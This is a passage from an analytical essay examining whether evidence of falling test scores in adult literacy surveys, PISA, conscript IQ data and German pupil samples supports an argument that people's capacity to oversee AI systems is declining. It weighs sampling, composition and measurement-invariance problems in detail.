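The adult survey is more relevant to the present, because its participants already vote, work and run institutions. The 2023 round covered 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Relationship of the Survey of Adult Skills to other international adult skills surveys*. For the 27 that had taken part before, the OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports that literacy rose in 2, was stable in 14 and fell in 11. Numeracy rose in 8, was stable in 12 and fell in 7.

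Some of the largest falls are doubtful. Literacy scores fell most in Poland (31 points), Lithuania (28), South Korea (23) and New Zealand (21). Three of these four countries are among the six where the OECD found suspicious answers clustered around a few interviewers. In Poland the problem went beyond those interviewers, and the OECD attaches a warning to the country's results.

The share of American adults at Level 1 or below in literacy rose sharply, from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, according to IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education. The share at Level 3 or above fell from 48% to 44%, and the average literacy score fell from 271 to 258. The average numeracy score fell from 255 to 249.

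Education Week (2024) gives examples of what the levels mean. An adult at Level 2, the American average, can use a website to find out how to order a recycling cart but would struggle to find a book's author with a library search engine. People below Level 1 cannot compare the dates on grocery labels to see which item was packed first.

In VICE's *Americans Can’t Read*, the head of the US statistics agency that ran the survey called the change "substantial" and larger than normal for an international assessment. The speed of the change is a reason for caution, because younger adults replace older ones too slowly to explain it. With a turnover of about 12%, the share with low literacy would have to be 75 percentage points higher among the newcomers than among the people they replaced to raise the overall share by nine points (9 ÷ 0.12).

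Low participation is the main concern. The OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* reports an American response rate of 28%, against a target of 70%. The final sample was 3,765 people, below the standard minimum of 5,000. The OECD advises "medium caution" with the American results, its second-highest warning. When it tried other ways of weighting each country's sample to match the population, no country's average moved by more than four points. The American fall was about 12 points, so known imbalances in education or employment probably do not explain it. However, weighting cannot correct for unrecorded characteristics, such as patience with a long test.

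The methods changed too. In 2023 everyone took the test on a tablet, whereas about a quarter of participants in the first cycle had used paper. The OECD also added more digital texts and more questions about judging the accuracy of information. It ran a trial that supported comparing the old and new versions, and widened the margins of error to allow for the change.

Two further changes affect people at the bottom of the scale. The OECD now counts basic reading exercises towards the scores of very weak readers, and it estimates scores for people who cannot take the test because of a language barrier. The first group made up 4.8% of the United States sample and the second 0.9%, which together is too small to account for a nine-point rise. Most of the very weak readers would also have been in the lowest-scoring group under the old method.

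*U.S. Adults With Low Literacy and Numeracy Skills*, from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), puts low literacy at 23% in 2017, not 19%. The higher figure appears to include adults who could not take the test, some of whom would have received an estimated score in the 2023 survey. The like-for-like rise is therefore probably between five and nine percentage points. The rise is recent whichever baseline is right, because NCES's *Highlights of PIAAC 2017 U.S. Results* reports no significant change between 2012–14 and 2017.

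Changes in the makeup of the population explain part of the trend in some countries. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reweights the 2023 results to match the age, gender and immigrant background of the earlier population. With this adjustment, Austria's increase in low-skilled adults shrinks from about ten percentage points to six. In seven countries, including Canada, Norway and Sweden, the adjusted share of low-skilled adults fell. The OECD describes the effect of immigration on average literacy as notable but relatively small. Immigration is unlikely to be the main reason for the American rise, because the University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025) finds that the mix of immigrants and native-born people within the low-literacy group was stable between 2012 and 2023.

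School and adult tests sometimes give conflicting results for the same young people. Over the decade, PISA reading scores fell by 55 points in Finland and 60 in Norway, among the steepest falls anywhere. Yet literacy among 16- to 24-year-olds in the adult survey rose only in these two countries and England. Most of the young Finns and Norwegians were 15 while PISA scores were falling. They may have caught up after leaving school, since literacy in both countries tends to keep improving until about age 30. Low response rates, only 34% in Finland and 41% in Norway, may also have inflated the adult results. Either way, a poor PISA result does not reliably predict how well the same people will read as adults.

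### The claim that Gen Z is the first generation to decline

The best-known public claim of decline combines school test results with IQ scores. In January 2026, the neuroscientist and educator Jared Cooney Horvath told the Senate Commerce Committee's *Plugged Out* (2026), a hearing on technology and young people, that "our kids are less cognitively capable than we were at their age" (quoted in FOX 13 News, *Doctors warn Senate that Gen Z cognitively underperformed previous generation*). According to *The U.S. spent $30 billion to ditch textbooks for laptops and tablets* (Rogelberg, 2026), Horvath believes Gen Z is the first generation in modern history to score lower on standardised tests than the one before.

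Horvath writes in *Written Testimony* that cognitive performance rose for most of the 20th century, then levelled off and reversed in many Western countries from the mid-2000s. The stronger "first generation" claim does not appear there.

The decline began even earlier in the countries with the best records. Conscripts' scores peaked among men born in the late 1970s in Finland and around 1980 in Denmark, well before Gen Z, which usually means people born between 1997 and 2012. The adult survey also suggests that the problem is not confined to the young. In most countries, literacy fell or stayed the same among older adults, who left school long before classrooms had laptops. In the United States, people aged 55 to 65 made up about a quarter of low-literacy adults in both 2012 and 2023.

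PISA cannot support the claim either. It began testing 15-year-olds in 2000, when most of Gen Z's parents were already older than that. The 28-point fall in reading between 2015 and 2025 is a difference between older and younger members of Gen Z, since the pupils tested were born around 1999 and 2009 respectively.

Horvath also cites two studies of cognitive trends that do not support him well. Dutton and colleagues reviewed only studies that found declines, and the meta-analysis of attention tests by Andrzejewski and colleagues has "better test performance" in its title.

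Horvath's main argument against classroom technology relies on a table that summarises 398 meta-analyses. The table lists an average effect on learning of −0.13, and −0.30 for programmes that give every pupil a laptop. Horvath got these figures by subtracting 0.42, which he takes to be the average effect of ordinary teaching, from the effects that researchers reported. The reported effects were +0.29 and +0.12, so pupils with the technology did somewhat better than the comparison groups.

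Subtracting 0.42 counts ordinary teaching twice when a study compares a class using laptops with a class taught in the ordinary way, because an effect of zero in that study already means the laptops did as well as ordinary teaching. The idea behind the subtraction is reasonable, since school hours are limited and a method that teaches less than whatever it replaces will lower results even if pupils learn something from it. Horvath's figures for reading on screens are more persuasive, because they compare screens with paper directly and he leaves them unadjusted. They show a loss of 0.16 in comprehension, or about 2 points on an IQ scale.

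He also says that more computer use in class consistently goes with lower PISA scores, and that any apparent benefit of light use comes from pupils' unfamiliarity with computerised tests. In the 2025 results, however, the OECD finds that moderate use of devices for learning goes with higher science scores, and excessive use with lower ones. Both findings are correlations, so neither shows whether the devices affected scores.

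### A stronger case than IQ scores, with limits

PISA is better evidence than the IQ record for premise 1, that average scores fell. It covers many more countries, tests girls as well as boys, and shows a clear decline in reading and mathematics in most rich countries.

Premise 6, that people with more of the tested ability are better at oversight, is also more plausible for skills tests. A caseworker who suspects that an AI system is rejecting valid benefit claims has to read case files, compare figures and notice when an explanation does not fit. Those tasks are much more like PISA reading or science questions than matrix puzzles. Auditors also have to read long documents, the kind of text pupils struggled with most.

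The similarity between these tests and auditing also weakens the argument. Science is the closest of the three PISA subjects to auditing, because pupils have to interpret data critically and judge whether evidence supports a conclusion. Science scores have fallen least, and the share of top performers in science has not changed since 2015. Learned skills are also easier to recover than a general ability would be, because people can study or practise them at any age.

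The American adult survey is the most direct evidence for the forum essay, but its quality is the weakest of the major results. Taken at face value, it shows that many more people would struggle to understand a letter explaining why an automated system had turned them down, or to write an appeal. That would weaken the part of oversight that relies on complaints from affected people to alert officials to errors. The survey provides much less evidence about the officials' abilities. Literacy is also only slightly related to whether people feel able to influence politics. Across the countries surveyed, 16% of adults with low skills and 18% of those with medium skills strongly believed that they could.

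## Whether the people tested have changed

An average score can fall without anybody doing worse than before if different people take the test. Premise 2 of the oversight argument is that the fall in scores is not due to a change in who took the tests. Two kinds of change could make this premise false. In a composition effect, the population changes, for example because people move in or because some families have more children than others. In a selection effect, the population stays the same but a different part of it takes the test.

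### How an average moves when nobody's score does

Suppose one group in a country averages 92 on an IQ test and everybody else averages 100. If the group grows from 10% to 20% of the population, the national average falls from 99.2 to 98.4, though nobody's score has changed. The size of this composition effect, 0.8 points, is the change in the group's share multiplied by the gap in scores (0.10 × 8).

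A selection effect can raise average scores even when ability hasn't changed. Suppose young men always average 100, but an army doesn't test all of them, and those it leaves out always average 92. When the army tests 93% of the men, those it tests average 100.6. When it tests 83%, they average 101.6, so the recorded average rises by one point. If ability had fallen by one point over the same years, the recorded average would not have changed.

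A selection effect makes the records misrepresent the population, whereas a composition effect changes the population's actual average. That change can matter less for oversight than it seems to. If a country's average falls because lower-scoring people have moved in, the country still has all the able people it had before, and probably a few more.

The Danish conscript record resembles the army example, because a growing share of men had medical exemptions. If exempted men would have averaged 8 points below all young men, their growing absence raised the recorded average by about 0.8 points, nearly offsetting the one-point drop that coincided with the switch to computers. If the gap was 15 points, their absence raised the average by 1.5 points, and the true decline was larger than the recorded one. The gap is unknown because these men did not take the test.

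Selection can also make scores fall. In *The Other Type of Flynn Effect*, a blogger suspects that it caused the drop in German secondary school pupils' figural reasoning scores between 2012 and 2022. Secondary schools became much less selective over that decade, so the later samples may have included more weak pupils. The blogger did not have the study's data and could not check this, but there is a precedent. An earlier German study seemed to show that teaching the same curriculum in fewer school years had lowered pupils' IQ scores by nine points. According to the blogger, that loss disappeared in studies that allowed for selection. The American SAPA survey has a similar weakness because its participants chose to take part.

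### The fertility and immigration hypotheses

Most of the debate about composition concerns two hypotheses. According to the fertility hypothesis, people with low scores have more children than those with high scores, and because differences in ability are partly inherited, each generation scores a little lower than the last. *The Flynn Effect in Families* (Sundet 2014) names the psychologist Richard Lynn as a proponent. Lynn also co-wrote the review that the forum essay cites for the reversal of the Flynn effect. Scores rose for most of the 20th century, and *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg 2019) explains that the hypothesis accounts for this by supposing that better schooling, nutrition and health hid the genetic decline until those improvements ran out.

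The immigration hypothesis is that people arriving from countries with lower average scores bring down the average in the country they move to. In *The Future of Intelligence and the Flynn Effect*, Rindermann (2018) used migration, unequal birth rates and four other factors to predict that scores in developed countries will stagnate or fall this century.

Both hypotheses had support among the 75 intelligence researchers surveyed in *Survey of expert opinion on intelligence* (Rindermann, Becker and Coyle, 2017). They credited the 20th-century rise in scores to better health, nutrition, education and living standards, and considered genetic changes unimportant. They attributed a possible end or reversal of the rise mainly to differences in fertility (acting through both genes and upbringing), migration, declining education and the influence of the media. The 17 respondents who were experts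 on the Flynn effect itself gave similar answers.

The survey shows that these ideas had support among researchers, but it is weak evidence that they are right. In an earlier paper on the same survey, Rindermann, Becker and Coyle (2016) report that they emailed 1,345 people and got 265 responses, a rate of 20%, compared with 65% for a similar survey in the 1980s. The questionnaire took 40 to 90 minutes. Only 70 of the first 228 respondents finished it, according to the slides for Rindermann, Coyle and Becker's *2013 survey of expert opinion on intelligence*. The researchers accept that self-selection could have biased the results, although they saw no sign that politics determined who took part.

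The experts answered between May 2013 and March 2014, four years before the best test of these hypotheses was published. Their two opinions about genes are also hard to reconcile. If a population's genetic makeup changes too slowly to raise scores by three points a decade, it also changes too slowly to lower them at that rate.

### Whether low scorers have more children

The fertility hypothesis begins with a claim about births, which researchers can check using population registers. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, matched the army test scores of Norwegian-born men to the children registered to them. The data cover 953,692 men born between 1950 and 1981. Men with high scores became fathers later but had more children overall than men with low scores, mainly because many of the lowest-scoring men had none.

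Bratsberg and Rogeberg also looked at the men born in 1950–71, who had reached 50, and calculated that if every child inherited the father's score, the next generation would average about half a point higher. The relationship between score and number of children held steady while the number of children per man fell from 1.9 to 1.5 and the welfare state expanded, which some proponents had expected to encourage births among low scorers. A Swedish study of men born between 1951 and 1967 found the same pattern.

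This evidence mostly leaves out women, because few of them took the army test. Studies elsewhere have found that high-scoring women have fewer children, and that this relationship is stronger for women than for men, so the net effect across both sexes in Norway is unknown. Bratsberg and Rogeberg cite an Icelandic study that found that people with more of the gene variants associated with education had fewer children, which implied a loss of 0.3 IQ points a decade.

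Sear and Townsend (2023), in *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept*, warn against overinterpreting this kind of genetic score, which can reflect differences in culture and ancestry as well as the effects of genes. They object mainly to the term "dysgenic", which comes from eugenics and carries the eugenic assumption that people who score higher are worth more to society. They do not dispute the Norwegian findings, and point out that these contradict what eugenicists usually claim.

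Even if the Icelandic estimate is right, the genetic decline is only 0.3 points a decade. Scores among Norwegian men born after 1975 fell roughly eleven times as fast. A genetic decline of that size, no longer hidden by environmental gains, would therefore explain only a small part of the Norwegian fall.

### The Norwegian comparison of brothers

Comparing brothers tests many of the ways a population can change at once, while counting births tests only one. If low-scoring families have more children, a growing share of young men will come from those families, but this would not make a younger brother score lower than his older brother, because full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents. If something in the environment is lowering everyone's scores year by year, it should affect the younger brother more, and he should score lower by about as much as the national average fell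 between their births.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, applied this test to Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Military testing was compulsory, so they had scores for the large majority of these men, and official registers showed which men were brothers. They first measured the trend across families by averaging the scores of first-born sons in each birth year. The average rose until the 1975 cohort and then fell.

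Measuring the trend within families is harder, because younger brothers tend to score lower whatever the national trend. In *Intelligence test scores and birth order among young Norwegian men* (2007), Bjerkedal and colleagues compared 63,951 pairs of adjacent brothers. The older brothers averaged 5.18 and the younger ones 4.93 on the army's nine-point scale, a difference of about 1.9 IQ points. The scores were relative to other men tested in the same year, so the national trend cannot explain the difference. Researchers who compared brothers without accounting for birth order would mistake this gap for a decline.

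Bratsberg and Rogeberg began with a fairly simple model that used every available score. It treated each man's score as the sum of a family average, a birth-order effect, a birth-year effect and chance. The model reproduced the rise and the turning point around 1975, but only about 35% of the decline that followed. Taken at face value, this means that differences between families account for almost two-thirds of the decline, which is what the composition hypotheses predict.

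They then found that more men were missing scores towards the end of the period, and that these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. As in the invented army example, the loss of low scorers kept the recorded average up. It also distorts a comparison of brothers, because younger brothers who would have scored badly drop out of the data.

Their second model used families in which the first two children were boys, and corrected for the missing scores and for regression to the mean. Regression occurs because a boy with a top score has usually been lucky in several ways, so his brother will tend to score above average but lower than he did. The model also allowed the birth-order gap to change over time, as it might if more younger sons began to finish upper secondary school.

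With these corrections, the trend within families accounted for 0.98 of the decline, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.20. Scores fell by 0.33 points a year within families and 0.34 across them. This is the most helpful result in the intelligence test record for the oversight argument, because it shows a real decline among Norwegian-born men that a change in the mix of families cannot explain. The decline, at 3.4 points a decade, is also twice as fast as the one among Finnish conscripts.

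### How much depends on the correction

The second model raises the estimate from 0.35 to 0.98, so the finding depends heavily on that model. It estimates scores for men who have none from their brothers' scores. This is reasonable, since Bratsberg and Rogeberg found in their later study of fertility that men without scores also resembled the lowest-scoring group in how many children they had. But if the missing men were closer to average than the model implies, the true within-family share is below 0.98.

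Some evidence does not need the correction. Sundet describes an earlier comparison of brothers from the first years of the decline, when coverage was still high, at over 90% for nearly all the cohorts born between 1962 and 1981. The method relied on the spacing between brothers. If scores fall by a fixed amount each year, brothers born five years apart should differ by more than brothers born one year apart, and the extra difference per year gives the trend within families.

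The table shows the results in IQ points per year of birth.

| Study | Birth years | Trend in the population | Trend between brothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundet | 1950–56 | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Sundet | 1960–65 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Sundet | 1976–83 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Bratsberg and Rogeberg, corrected | After 1975, up to 1991 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

In the middle period, when national scores were flat, the spacing between brothers made no difference. The match in 1976–83 is therefore probably not a side effect of wide spacing itself, which might be bad for a younger brother if, for instance, parents have less energy by then.

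Sundet's results only partly replicate the finding, because they come from the same army's test and many of the same men. But they make it unlikely that the correction created the whole finding.

Sundet's data also show a composition effect. Norwegian families became smaller between the pre-war cohorts and those born in the early 1950s, and children from small families tend to score higher. This shift accounted for about 20% of the rise in scores over those years. Changes in family size have had no appreciable effect since. The decline of 1976–83 was concentrated in families with three children or fewer, a pattern the fertility hypothesis does not predict. Scores in these families fell by about 0.2 points a year, compared with less than 0.1 in larger families.

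### American siblings

Outside Scandinavia, the most relevant sibling data come from the United States and seem to point the other way, though they concern a rise in scores rather than a fall. A long-running national survey has followed women born between 1957 and 1964 and tested their children in mathematics and reading, and the children born later did better. *It Runs in the Family* (Wänström, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2023) notes that an earlier analysis found most of this rise between families rather than within them. The paper's own study, which had mathematics scores for 9,233 children of 4,055 mothers, found that children did better on all three tests, and improved faster with age, when their mother had her first child later.

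The survey's design probably explains this. All the mothers were born within eight years of each other, so a child born in 2000 had a much older mother than a child born in 1980. American women who have children later tend to be better educated and to score higher themselves. The survey's later-born children therefore came from more advantaged families, and would have scored higher even if American children as a whole had not changed.

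The blogger who questioned the German results also reanalysed these data. The total rise was about 0.65 standard deviations, or 10 IQ points. Adjusting for the mother's education and test score reduced this to about 4 points, and comparing siblings reduced it to roughly zero. The blogger also looked for a rise and reversal within families, as seen in Norway, but did not find one.

We can infer little about Norway from that last result, because the American sample is far smaller and the blogger accepts that the trends in the two countries may have differed in kind. The sibling result also depends on the blogger's choice to leave out birth order, which in this survey is so closely tied to birth year that the two are difficult to separate. With birth order included, scores rose by about 3 points within families, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The American data do show how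 large a composition effect can be when researchers follow the children of one generation of mothers and treat them as a sample of the country.

### What comparing brothers leaves open

The Norwegian design rules out genetic change as a main cause of the decline, along with changes in how common any home feature shared by brothers was across the country, such as having parents with little education. It is less able to rule out small contributions. At the bottom of the interval, 0.79, differences between families would account for about a fifth of the decline, or 0.7 points a decade, which is enough to include a genetic effect of the size estimated for Iceland.

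Bratsberg and Rogeberg left immigrants out of their study, so it cannot show how immigration affected the average of all young men in Norway, but it does show that scores fell steeply even without immigrants. By the arithmetic of the first invented example, if immigrants and their children averaged 15 points less than everyone else, their share of the people tested would have to grow by about 23 percentage points in ten years to lower the average by 3.4 points. Few countries have seen so large a rise. The much smaller Danish decline, of 0.9 to 1.9 points over two decades of births, would require a rise of only 6 to 13 percentage points, so immigration is harder to dismiss as an explanation there.

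Comparisons between countries have given conflicting answers about migration. Woodley of Menie and colleagues collected 66 declines in scores and found that scores fell faster where immigration per head was higher. An index of natural selection on general ability did not predict the declines. That result is notable because Woodley of Menie supports the fertility hypothesis and, as Sear and Townsend mention, has co-written two books on it. In *Is the Flynn effect related to migration?*, Pietschnig, Voracek and Gittler found little evidence that migration, fertility or mortality explained falling scores.

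The second conclusion is safer for fertility, since both analyses support it. The question is still open for immigration. The first analysis includes only declines, so it cannot show what separates countries where scores fell from countries where they rose. Immigration also tends to be higher in rich countries that changed in many other ways. A better test would track the scores of native-born people and immigrants separately. The OECD's reweighting of its adult skills results is a step toward this.

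The Norwegian study ends with men born in 1991, who were adults before most teenagers had smartphones. Extending it will be difficult. Norway no longer requires every young man to appear before a draft board. Women now face conscription too, and only about 15% of each cohort completes military service, according to Wahlkrantz and Melin. In Sweden, roughly 5% of each cohort is conscripted. The Norwegian army is also exploring whether to let people take the test at home without supervision. Any of these changes could easily cause a rise or fall in future scores.

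Bratsberg and Rogeberg's study does not identify what caused the decline. They call the cause environmental, by which they mean anything that changed over time and affected brothers differently. Changes in schooling, leisure habits or how well the test suits the people taking it would all qualify. The army still uses the vocabulary questions it wrote in 1954, and a man born in 1990 may know fewer of those words than his older brother did without being any worse at reasoning. A comparison of brothers could not distinguish this from a loss of ability, because both would appear as a decline within families. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, attribute the Norwegian decline mainly to the vocabulary and arithmetic tests, and not to general ability.

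## Whether the tests still measure the same thing

Premise 3 of the oversight argument is that falling scores reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in what the tests measure. The Norwegian army's test, for example, uses vocabulary questions from 1954, so a lower score on it could reflect either.

Psychologists try to separate these explanations by checking for measurement invariance, which holds when people of equal ability have the same expected score regardless of their group or the year they take the test. They often use this check to compare groups tested at the same time. If a test's instructions contain words that members of an ethnic minority tend not to know, they might lose five IQ points for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Generations can differ in the same way. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues applied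 the check to birth cohorts on five intelligence tests and found that gains in the underlying abilities could not explain the whole rise in scores.

### The one-factor model

Nobody can observe ability directly, so psychologists infer a latent ability from the pattern of people's answers. The simplest model puts one latent ability behind several subtests. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, write a person's score on each subtest as

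score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is at the zero point of the scale, which researchers usually set at the average of one group. The loading is how many points the expected score rises with each extra unit of ability, so a subtest with a high loading depends strongly on the shared ability. The error term covers everything else, including luck and any specific ability needed for only one subtest, such as knowing many words.

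Suppose an army gives the same subtests in 1990 and 2010. A fall in the average score equals the loading times the fall in average ability only if the rest of the equation has stayed the same. If the intercept has dropped, everybody in 2010 loses the same number of points whatever their ability. If the loading has changed, the number of points lost or gained depends on the person's ability. The strictest version of invariance also requires the error term to vary by the same amount in both years. When all three parameters are equal, a change in average scores must come from a change in latent ability.

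Researchers detect a shift in a subtest's intercept by comparing score changes across subtests. A real loss of the shared ability should lower every subtest in proportion to its loading. If one subtest falls much further than its loading predicts, its intercept has probably moved. To test for this, researchers fit a series of models that hold more and more parameters equal across years and check whether the fit gets worse.

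Many studies don't test the intercepts. Wicherts reviewed 110 invariance studies published in psychology journals in 2005, and only 27 tested them. Of the 69 that reported invariance in their abstracts, 16 could rule out a difference in intercepts. Leaving intercepts out can change a study's conclusion. An earlier study of a Dutch children's intelligence test compared loadings and found little bias against minorities. When Wicherts and Dolan added the intercepts, they found severe bias.

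### A fall in the total without a fall in ability

A worked example shows how much a single subtest can affect the results. In this hypothetical example, three subtests (matrices, arithmetic and vocabulary) each have a standard deviation of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.5. In the one-factor model, the correlation between two subtests is the product of their loadings, so each loading is √0.5, or about 0.71. The words in the vocabulary subtest then go out of fashion, and the average vocabulary score drops by 0.6 standard deviations, although nobody's ability has changed and the other two averages stay the same.

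The sum of the three scores falls by 0.6. Its variance is 6 (3 from the subtests plus 6 × 0.5 from the correlations between them), so its standard deviation is √6, or 2.45. The sum therefore falls by 0.6 ÷ 2.45 = 0.245 standard deviations, or 3.7 IQ points.

The vocabulary drop alone is 9 points on an IQ scale, so simple averaging would give a 3-point fall in the total. The actual fall is larger because an average of several subtests varies less from person to person than a single subtest does, and the IQ scale rescales that narrower spread to a standard deviation of 15.

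A real loss of ability could produce the same total. Because the loadings are equal, it would lower each subtest by 0.2 standard deviations. Dividing by the loading of 0.71 gives a loss of latent ability of 0.28 standard deviations, or 4.2 points.

| What happened | Matrices (SD) | Arithmetic (SD) | Vocabulary (SD) | Total (IQ points) | Latent ability (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words dated | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −3.7 | 0 |
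| Ability fell | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −3.7 | −4.2 |

Someone who sees only the total cannot tell the two rows apart. A fall of 3.7 points is about twice the whole Danish decline and slightly more than Norway's decline over a decade.

### The Norwegian army test

Norway's army test is very similar to this example, with 30 numeracy questions, 36 figure matrices modelled on Raven's, and 54 questions on word similarities. Nordmo and colleagues used it to check whether Norwegian scores are comparable across years. They fitted the factor model to successive cohorts, and also used a model in which the year of testing can affect either general ability or one subtest directly.

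Scores rose until 1993 mainly because of gains in figure matrices, and later fell mainly because of losses in word comprehension and numerical reasoning. Nordmo and colleagues conclude that a change in the general factor does not explain the decline. The men in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* took the same test, so the decline between brothers was presumably in word comprehension and numerical reasoning as well.

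Norwegian arithmetic scores ended up lower than in 1957, while matrix scores have been steady for a generation. According to a summary on the forum of RIOT IQ, which sells an intelligence test, Nordmo and colleagues believe word scores fell because 1950s vocabulary has become dated, and arithmetic scores fell because Norwegian schools moved from hand calculation to mathematical concepts.

The blogger Cremieux reports in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect* that the subtests' loadings on the general factor changed over the years, and that the model fitted unacceptably badly whenever the researchers forced the intercepts to be equal across cohorts. So neither of the main conditions for comparing scores was met.

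Cremieux concludes from this that the population's intelligence has hardly changed beyond what demographic shifts would predict. That claim is too strong, because when invariance fails, scores from different years are not comparable. The change in general ability is therefore unknown, though it might be zero.

With only three subtests, the averages also have more than one possible explanation. Suppose matrices scores stayed level while words and arithmetic scores each fell by 0.3 standard deviations. General ability may have stayed the same while two specific skills declined. Or general ability may have fallen by enough to lower all three scores by 0.3, while people got better at matrices in particular by the same amount. Both explanations fit the averages equally well. Wicherts and Dolan explain that researchers can estimate a change in general ability without bias only if enough of the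 subtests are invariant, and researchers cannot tell which ones are from the averages alone.

The first account is more plausible. The drop in word and arithmetic scores has ordinary explanations, and matrices are usually among the best single measures of general ability. The second account also depends on a coincidence, because the gain specific to matrices would have to cancel the general loss year after year. But people made large gains specific to matrices before 1993, and those gains could have continued for a while.

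*Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* (Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson, 2024) reports that the matrices and word questions in the Norwegian test have stayed roughly the same since 1954, but that the numeracy part "has undergone some changes over the years". Accounts of the Norwegian data often describe the test as unchanged, but a revision could by itself have moved arithmetic scores. Conscripts also get only six minutes for the 54 word questions, less than seven seconds each, so a lower score could mean that they worked more slowly.

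Helland-Riise and colleagues also analysed the matrix answers of 113,671 young people tested between 2011 and 2017, and found that the matrix test measures poorly at the upper end of the scale. If the same was true earlier, the flat matrix scores could hide a small rise or fall among the most able. The army's switch to computers in 2011 doesn't affect the trend data, which end in 2008.

### German pupils and figural reasoning

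The best evidence for premise 3 comes from Germany. In *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, a team led by Sandra Oberleiter of the University of Vienna examined whether a fall in scores would remain after a test of measurement invariance. They analysed the answers of 19,474 pupils aged about 15 or 16 in 2012, 2018 and 2022. The pupils had 14 minutes for 16 questions. Each question showed a sequence of three geometric figures, and the pupil had to choose the next two, with three options for each. An answer counted only if both choices were right, so the chance of guessing correctly was one in nine.

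The researchers collected the data during the German rounds of PISA, from representative samples of all 15-year-olds. This makes it less likely that scores fell because secondary schools became less selective, which is what the blogger who questioned the result suspected.

For questions with right and wrong answers, each question's difficulty serves as the intercept. Invariance held under the strictest version of the model, where an index of fit with a maximum of 1 fell from 0.968 to 0.964, well within the usual tolerance of 0.01. Latent ability nevertheless fell, by about the same amount for girls and boys.

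| Period | Test format | Change in latent ability (d) | IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2018 | Paper, then computer | −0.25 | −3.75 |
| 2018 to 2022 | Computer both times | −0.09 | −1.4 |
| 2012 to 2022 | Paper, then computer | −0.34 | −5.1 |

The points in the table are d multiplied by 15. They are lower than some figures in the paper because it describes the fall between 2012 and 2018 as 5.4 to 7.0 points over six years, when those numbers are rates per decade. The paper's rate for the full period, 4.68 points a decade, is slightly too low, because it fits only if 2012 to 2022 counts as 11 years.

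A loss of 5 points in ten years is large and faster than the Norwegian decline. Almost three-quarters of it occurred between 2012 and 2018, when the test moved from paper to computer. The paper argues that invariance rules out the change of format as an explanation, but invariance can rule out only some of the effects that a change of format might have.

Suppose that working on a screen makes every question harder, in proportion to the question's loading. If c stands for the size of the effect, the expected score on a question becomes

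(intercept − c × loading) + loading × ability = intercept + loading × (ability − c)

The right-hand side is the expected score of a pupil whose ability is lower by c and who answers the original question on paper. The two cases produce identical data, so no invariance test can distinguish them. Such a test can only detect a change that affects some questions out of proportion to their loadings, such as one figure appearing blurred on the screen.

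An effect would be exactly proportional only by coincidence, but a nearly proportional one could still go undetected. The most likely candidates are effects that interfere with the reasoning itself. For example, pupils who cannot make pencil marks on the figures have to hold more in mind, which may matter most on the questions that demand the most reasoning. A general loss of effort could also go undetected, whether or not the test format changed.

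The size of the format effect in Germany is unknown. Danish conscripts' scores dropped by about one point when their test moved to computers. If moving to computers lowered German pupils' scores by the same amount, 2.75 points of the fall between 2012 and 2018 would remain unexplained. The two tests differ, so this is only a rough guide. A trial that randomly assigned pupils to paper or screen would give a better estimate.

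The fall between 2018 and 2022 does not have this problem, because pupils used computers both times. The fall is 1.4 points in latent ability but only 0.75 points in raw scores. The pandemic closed schools during those years, so the fall may not represent a longer trend.

The German result also concerns a narrower ability than g. All 16 questions test figural reasoning, so that is the latent ability they measure. If pupils got worse at figural reasoning alone, the model would show a fall in latent ability and invariance would still hold. In Norway, where the subtests cover three kinds of task, the same change would appear as a shift in the intercept for matrices. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. The German pupils probably got worse at figural reasoning, by an uncertain amount, but the study does not show whether they got worse at anything else.

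### Are mental abilities moving apart?

Oberleiter and several colleagues have also studied a broader explanation for the mixed trends, that people are becoming more specialised. If each generation specialises more than the last, the correlations between different abilities (the positive manifold), which g summarises, will weaken, and a single overall score will describe a person less well than it used to.

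*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* explains the idea with a decathlon. Athletes who do well in one event tend to do well in the others, so one could calculate an athletic g. If a decathlete starts to train only for the javelin, the total score rises at first because the javelin gains are larger than the losses in the other nine events. As the javelin gains get smaller, the total levels off and then falls, even though the athlete has become a better javelin thrower. Test scores could rise, level off and fall in the same way in a population that specialised from one generation to the next.

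An old test would make the fall look worse than it is if young people put their effort into skills that hardly existed when psychologists wrote the questions, such as programming. Their scores would reflect the loss of skills they have neglected, but not the new skills they have gained.

The most direct support comes from *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024), which compares two German-speaking samples, totalling 1,267 people, on six subtests between 2005 and 2024. The share of variation explained by a single factor fell by 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points. Scores rose on all six subtests, by 2.7 to 18.6 IQ points, and the weakest performers gained the most. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found a similar pattern among 1,392 Austrians tested in 2005, 2011 and 2018.

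Correlations can also weaken without specialisation if the spread of ability narrows, as happens when low scorers catch up. In the example with three subtests, one factor explains 50% of the variation. If the variance of ability shrinks by a fifth and nothing else changes, that share drops to 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9), which is about as large as the decline in the German-speaking samples.

Changes in who was sampled could also affect the results. In the Austrian study that ends in 2018, the share of participants in the top two education levels rose from 34% to 58% over 13 years. A better-educated sample would tend to score higher and could also have a narrower range of ability.

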